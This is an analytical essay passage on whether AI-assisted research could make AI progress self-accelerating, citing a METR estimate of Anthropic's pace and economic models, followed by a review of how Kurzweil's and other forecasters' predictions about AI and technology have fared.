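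In November 2026 METR published a direct estimate of Anthropic's pace of AI development. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an Argentine report, gives the main results. Progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores, which included unreleased models, was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. Growth in computing did not explain the change, and METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

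Anthropic had reported in September that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. The two findings are closer than they sound, because if AI accounts for 80% of a 0.9-fold gain, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling.

METR's report is the best evidence so far that the feedback has changed the trend, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make checking harder, but defended them because the details could help other companies go faster. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

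Epoch's index of released models is of limited help because an average since 2024 can hide a change in the past year. A faster pace also doesn't prove that the process sustains itself. If AI tools make research 1.7 times as fast and then speed it up no further, progress continues at the new speed. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to produce a further improvement at least as large.

### Whether each gain pays for the next

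Cunningham and colleagues turn that requirement into a number. They call the process a *self-sustaining acceleration* if progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computing. It depends on three quantities:

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the returns to research in AI algorithms, defined in the section on economic growth models, and e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point. The 6.5 is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (Euler's number), which is equivalent to the 15 points for a tenfold rise.

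They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. Each index point then has to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade alone would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 index points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found any benefit for engineers. If staff have since become four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point. On these figures, one additional point leads to about 0.56 of a further point, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. So the feedback can more than double the effect of an outside improvement, but it cannot keep progress accelerating.

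Reasonable changes to the inputs can reverse this result. If r were 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is only about a third of the cost of developing a model. By their rule that an input's effect is proportional to its share of spending, a fourfold gain in labour would raise total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point, which is far below either threshold.

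The average also doesn't show whether the effect has grown recently. If the fourfold gain had all come in the last nine of the 16 points, it would have averaged 15% over those nine. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues rely on this paper when they conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

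Crossing the threshold could also produce only a temporary spurt. If AI can improve only some stages of training, the other stages limit overall progress. Some methods also have little room left to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

The acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, without becoming much better at managing a hospital or running a factory. An index made up mostly of easily checked tasks would then rise steeply while the economy hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

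### Returns to software research

Today's measurements concern AI that helps people. If AI took over AI research completely, the number of AI researchers would depend on the computing available to run them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than present models.

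Such a workforce could keep accelerating without more chips only if the returns to research in software exceed 1, the threshold derived earlier for automated research. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill of METR estimated these returns from the history of three fields of AI research.

Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values at which progress would fade. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing in each field, which leaves out contributions from neighbouring fields and may include people who contributed little. The data also come from years when computing grew rapidly, so some gains attributed to researchers may have required bigger machines. In that case, the true returns would be lower than estimated. They could also be higher, because the estimates omit improvements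 made after the main stage of training.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, argue that past discoveries alone do not make new ones come fast enough for progress to accelerate. Acceleration would also require better AI to lead to more research.

Chan and colleagues use the averages from Ho and Whitfill to show how fast an explosion might be. Their equation is the hyperbola from the first section with B = 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the formula goes to infinity about two months later.

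That speed depends on an awkward assumption about λ, the exponent on research effort. The averages put it at 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress, even with some duplicated work. With the same returns to research, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and almost four years if it were 0.5. The returns determine whether progress accelerates at all, but we can infer little from them about how abrupt the change would be.

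Long training runs, which can take three months or more, also set a practical limit on how fast AI can progress. If progress were ten times as fast as it is now, the field would advance as much during a three-month run as it now does in two and a half years. Companies could improve an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much they could gain that way.

### Experiments need chips

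The main objection to an explosion in software is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for the final training of models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Millions of automated researchers would have to share that computing.

How much this matters again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between thinking and experiments. Suppose σ is 0.5, and researchers account for a third of the cost of research and experimental computing for the other two-thirds. Unlimited free researchers would then raise research effort by only half. If the pace of progress is proportional to effort, algorithms could improve at most 1.5 times as fast. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a 1.7-fold gain from AI, exceeds that limit, although the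 low end of its range does not. If the estimate is right, either σ is higher than 0.5 or researchers account for more than a third of the cost.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ from the way AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their findings were inconclusive. Much depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what works from small models, better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, that advantage disappears, and Chan and colleagues say the limited data then suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, but some methods prove useful only at the largest scale.

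Gundlach's finding about large models points to a similar constraint. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme formula in which capability equals training computing T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. When A is larger than T, better algorithms don't raise capability until someone builds a bigger computer. But companies may have found algorithms for large computers simply because they kept buying large computers. If chips had been scarce, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work on small computers, so the historical pattern may not show what automated researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips.

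Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies settle the question by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, a shortage of chips would soon limit how much extra automated researchers could contribute.

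## Forecasts and how they have fared

Until a company runs such an experiment, we can only forecast how fast any transition would go. Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990, and some of his critics have published their own. The pattern of hits and misses is some guide to which parts of an argument work, though a good score does not prove a method right, since a forecaster may be lucky or choose easy questions.

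### How Kurzweil scored himself

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He graded his predictions for 2009 himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%. He repeated that figure in an interview with Fortune (2017) and named self-driving cars by 2009 as one of his misses.

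He called a prediction "essentially correct" when the technology was only a few years away. He thought this fair because the book made its predictions by decade.

The score also depends on how Kurzweil divides the text into predictions. According to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie, Kurzweil had counted only 108 predictions in the same book a few months earlier and scored 102 of them (94%) as correct or essentially correct. By October, the number he considered only partly right or wrong had risen from 6 to 20.

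Many of the 115 predictions that Kurzweil counted as correct depend on a generous reading. He had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as true because people carried iPods and phones in their pockets. To defend his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, he cited a forecast that one type of stacked chip would reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015, which does not show that such chips were common in 2009. He counted his prediction about displays that project images onto the eye as correct because a few products existed, and pointed out that he had never said most displays would work that way.

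Rennie complained that the clearest successes were often unoriginal. In 1990 Kurzweil forecast that people would use portable computers to reach worldwide libraries and information services. But in 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and exchange messages. The service also sold train tickets.

### Independent grades

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised a more independent test. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". He allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but told the graders not to give him the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording. A statement counted as a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.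 Nine of the 18 volunteers finished, making 531 assessments in a randomised order.

Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements. He asked 34 volunteers to judge them against the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic, and they made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the shares in the table.

| Grader | Predictions for | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
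|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group, not randomised | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The programmer Dan Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions much more harshly, finding only 7% accurate. Much of the difference may come from how each grader treated compound predictions. If a typical prediction joins three statements, and each independently has a 42% chance of being true, all three will be true about 7% of the time. The two lists differ, so the close match with Luu's figure is partly a coincidence, but the calculation shows how graders can agree on most of the facts and report very different scores.

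Splitting a prediction into parts can also inflate a score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be used for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Graders who counted these as two predictions could mark the first false and the second true, even though the second was obvious in 1999. Other statements were too vague to grade with confidence. A participant in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* quoted one about employment consisting increasingly of the employee's own learning, and asked what Kurzweil meant.

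None of these scores has a proper baseline. Random guesses about the future would nearly all be false, so 42% is well above chance. Armstrong considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at judging himself. But we don't know how well an ordinary engineer's predictions from 1999 would have scored. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, which suggests that Kurzweil was typical of futurists. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions.

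The fall in Kurzweil's score from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019 matters more than either figure, because his method is supposed to work best over long periods. His defenders have suggested that he predicts the right events but gets the dates wrong. Most of his predictions will stay true once they come true, so his score will probably rise if people grade the same list again in 2029. That would support his general picture of the future, but not his date of 2045. If everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, his forecasts for 2029 will come true in 2059.

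### Hardware, AI and everything else

Judging from examples rather than a score, Kurzweil's forecasts about AI have been more accurate than those about hardware, and both have been more accurate than those about medicine, the economy and daily life. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* similarly wrote that Kurzweil overestimated change in hardware and biology but was much better on software.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
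|---|---|---|
| AI | A computer beats the world chess champion by 1998 | Happened in 1997 |
| AI | Neural networks in wide use by 2019 | Correct |
| AI | Telephones that translate speech commonly used by 2009 | First apps in 2009, good ones years later |
| Hardware | A brain's computing power for $4,000 by 2019 | Too early by a factor of hundreds |
| Hardware | Chips made from carbon nanotubes prevalent by 2019 | Silicon still dominant |
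| Medicine | Life expectancy rising by over a year per year by 2011 | About 0.2 years per year in the United States |
| Economy | Continuous American growth until 2019 | Deep recession in 2008–2009 |
| Daily life | Calls in which people seem physically present, by 2019 | Every grader marked it false |

The hardware forecast for 2019 was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $4,000 in 1999 money, or about $6,000 in 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a post on a sceptical blog, compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and ran 11 trillion operations a second, about 1,800 times slower than forecast. The iMac is an unfair choice because graphics cards offered far more computing for the money. A leading card cost about $1,200 and ran about 13 trillion operations a second in ordinary arithmetic, so $6,000 worth of them would still have been about 300 times too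 slow.

The 2001 essay's forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's computing power in 2023 was off by a factor of about 400, as found earlier. *Ray Kurzweil* (A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way, 2004) quotes the essay's most distant forecast for computing, that one cent would buy the capacity of the whole human race in 2059.

Kurzweil was too pessimistic about silicon chips when he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. Transistor features were still dozens of atoms across that year, not the few he expected, and the number of transistors on Nvidia's largest chips rose from 21 billion in 2017 to 80 billion in 2022, doubling about every two and a half years. He was also too optimistic about the technologies that would succeed silicon chips. Scientific American published his expectation that nanotube, optical, crystalline or molecular computing might take over, along with cubes made of thousands of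 layers of circuits. None of these has replaced the silicon chip, although manufacturers now stack hundreds of layers in flash memory.

Luu blames the errors in the hardware forecasts on extending a curve without asking what produced it. Transistors used to consume proportionally less power as they shrank, so engineers could run chips faster without overheating them. Around the time Kurzweil was forecasting double-exponential growth, engineers widely expected this benefit to end, and Luu recalls that lecturers were already teaching this to undergraduates.

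The life-expectancy forecast had a similar flaw. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining "almost a half a year every year" and that within a decade they would gain more than a year every year. At that pace, people's remaining life expectancy would increase as they aged. Luu found that the actual gain was 0.3 years per year worldwide, much of it from poor countries catching up, and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

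The law of accelerating returns is mainly about the price of computing, but Kurzweil's price forecasts were far less accurate than his forecasts of what AI could do. If AI had needed the computing power he attributed to the brain, at the price he forecast, it should have arrived years later than he predicted. Either the brain needs less computing than he thought, or AI does not need to match the brain, or companies made up the difference by spending more. In any of these cases, the relative accuracy of his AI forecasts does not support the calculation that led him to 2045.

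### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's best-known unresolved forecast is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. He has a $20,000 bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he was keeping the 2029 date, though a machine would probably pass sooner.

Machines have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with a language model, then say which was human. The judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular character.

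The bet sets a harder test. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high as two of the three people when the judges order all four by how human they seem. The two-hour interviews give judges time to look for errors that a five-minute chat would not expose.

At the end of 2026, this forecast looks far more plausible than it did in 1999, and Kurzweil deserves credit for keeping to it while most experts expected a much longer wait. But he also treats a pass as a sign that AI has reached general human-level intelligence. A machine could pass the test without being able to run a laboratory or repair a boiler, and AI companies still need people to supervise their research.

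### Sceptics and expert panels

Sceptics have also made forecasts that proved wrong. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of early AI researchers would fade and that their programs would fail to handle ambiguous language. Both predictions held for the next few decades. But he wrote that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and that progress would require non-digital machines. Digital computers have since beaten the world's best chess players and learned to translate ordinary text.

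Modis's S-curves also have a mixed record. His forecast for AIDS deaths succeeded, but his ceiling for internet use was far too low. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that research meets a "complexity brake", because each advance in understanding the mind reveals more to explain. They expected people still to be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near. It is too early to test that forecast, but the argument behind it has weakened. Allen and Greaves thought human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition, but today's language models came from training on huge amounts of text. Kurzweil made nearly the same mistake when he expected the software to come from brain scans.

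In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) began grading forecasts he had published a year earlier, with dates up to 2050. He colours a forecast green if it was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic, so readers can see the direction of his errors. Brooks reported that none of his predictions had been wrong in the first year. This was not difficult, because many of them said only that something would not happen before a distant date, such as flying cars going on general sale before 2036.

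One of those dates now looks about 8 years too late. Brooks did not expect any major American city to have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. People still occasionally help the cars remotely, so a strict judge might not count them as driverless, but passengers can already use the service Brooks described. Kurzweil's date for self-driving cars was about 15 years too early.

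Panels of careful forecasters have underestimated AI as well. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then got about 7%. They expected 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50%, a level reached about three years earlier than they had forecast.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions) and 80 experts. The superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Two companies' models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One unlikely event doesn't show that a 2.3% forecast was wrong, but both groups also underestimated progress on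 other AI tests.

Some optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. I. J. Good thought in 1964 that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and von Foerster's doomsday of November 2026 has come with world population growing by less than 1% a year. Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI improves on well-defined tests and overestimated how fast technology changes medicine, roads and homes. Both errors matter for forecasting a transition in the whole economy, which requires AI that does well on tests to also do useful work.

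### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI run from the late 2020s to the next century, partly because people are forecasting different events.

| Forecasters | Event | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts and colleagues in 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Same survey | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
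| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on exam and programming questions | Early 2030s for most of the period since 2023 |
| AI Futures Project, in a scenario of April 2025 | AI can do the work of an AI company's best programmers | 2027 |

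A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job, yet the AI researchers put the second event 69 years after the first. The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than most of the arguments between optimists and sceptics did. People may think of software when they read about tasks, but of a dentist or a priest when they read about occupations.

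The forecasters also differ. AI Impacts invited people who had published at leading AI conferences, who know the field but have no particular record as forecasters. Many did not reply, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Anyone can join Metaculus, which probably attracts people who already expect AI to matter. The AI Futures Project is a small group that builds detailed models of AI progress, so its dates depend heavily on a few assumptions.

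All these forecasts have changed. Between the 2022 survey and the following year, the researchers' date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Metaculus users moved their date from the middle of the century to the early 2030s between 2020 and 2023. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new version of its model that put fully automated programming about three years later than the old version had, but it moved its dates earlier again in 2026. Forecasters who change their dates this much in a year or two can't know very precisely when events decades away will happen, but revising a forecast in response to evidence is better than defending the old one, as Kurzweil did in 2010.

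### Forecasts of the transition itself

Forecasters disagree even more about what happens to the economy after human-level AI than about when it will arrive. In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that the rate of global technological improvement would then rise dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty.

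The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were far more doubtful. They gave about a 3% chance that gross world product would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Explosive growth is defined as 30% a year, so their probability for it must have been at most about 3%. Yet they thought general AI was 75% likely by 2100. Even if growth above 15% could happen only with general AI, these figures would imply about a 4% chance of such growth given general AI.

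*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a later study from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy and the public to forecast the American economy. In its fastest scenario, AI outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even for that scenario, the economists' median forecast was for growth below 5% a year. The study attributes most of the disagreement among forecasters to different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, and less to different views of how soon it will arrive.

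Part of the gap arises because the forecasts answer different questions. Technology could improve much faster without a matching rise in output growth if the improvements come in areas that make up a small share of spending. The fast scenario also leaves many tasks to people, so an economist could forecast 4% growth under it and still accept that growth would explode if machines did every job.

The rest looks like a real disagreement, and past accuracy does little to settle it. The superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, which is a reason to distrust their dates for general AI. But that error is weak evidence against their view of growth, since output could have kept growing at 3% even if AI had done as well as the boldest forecasters expected. Economists who doubted that computers would transform growth have been right so far, but in an economy where people still did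 most of the work that computers could not. The AI researchers have no record of forecasting growth.
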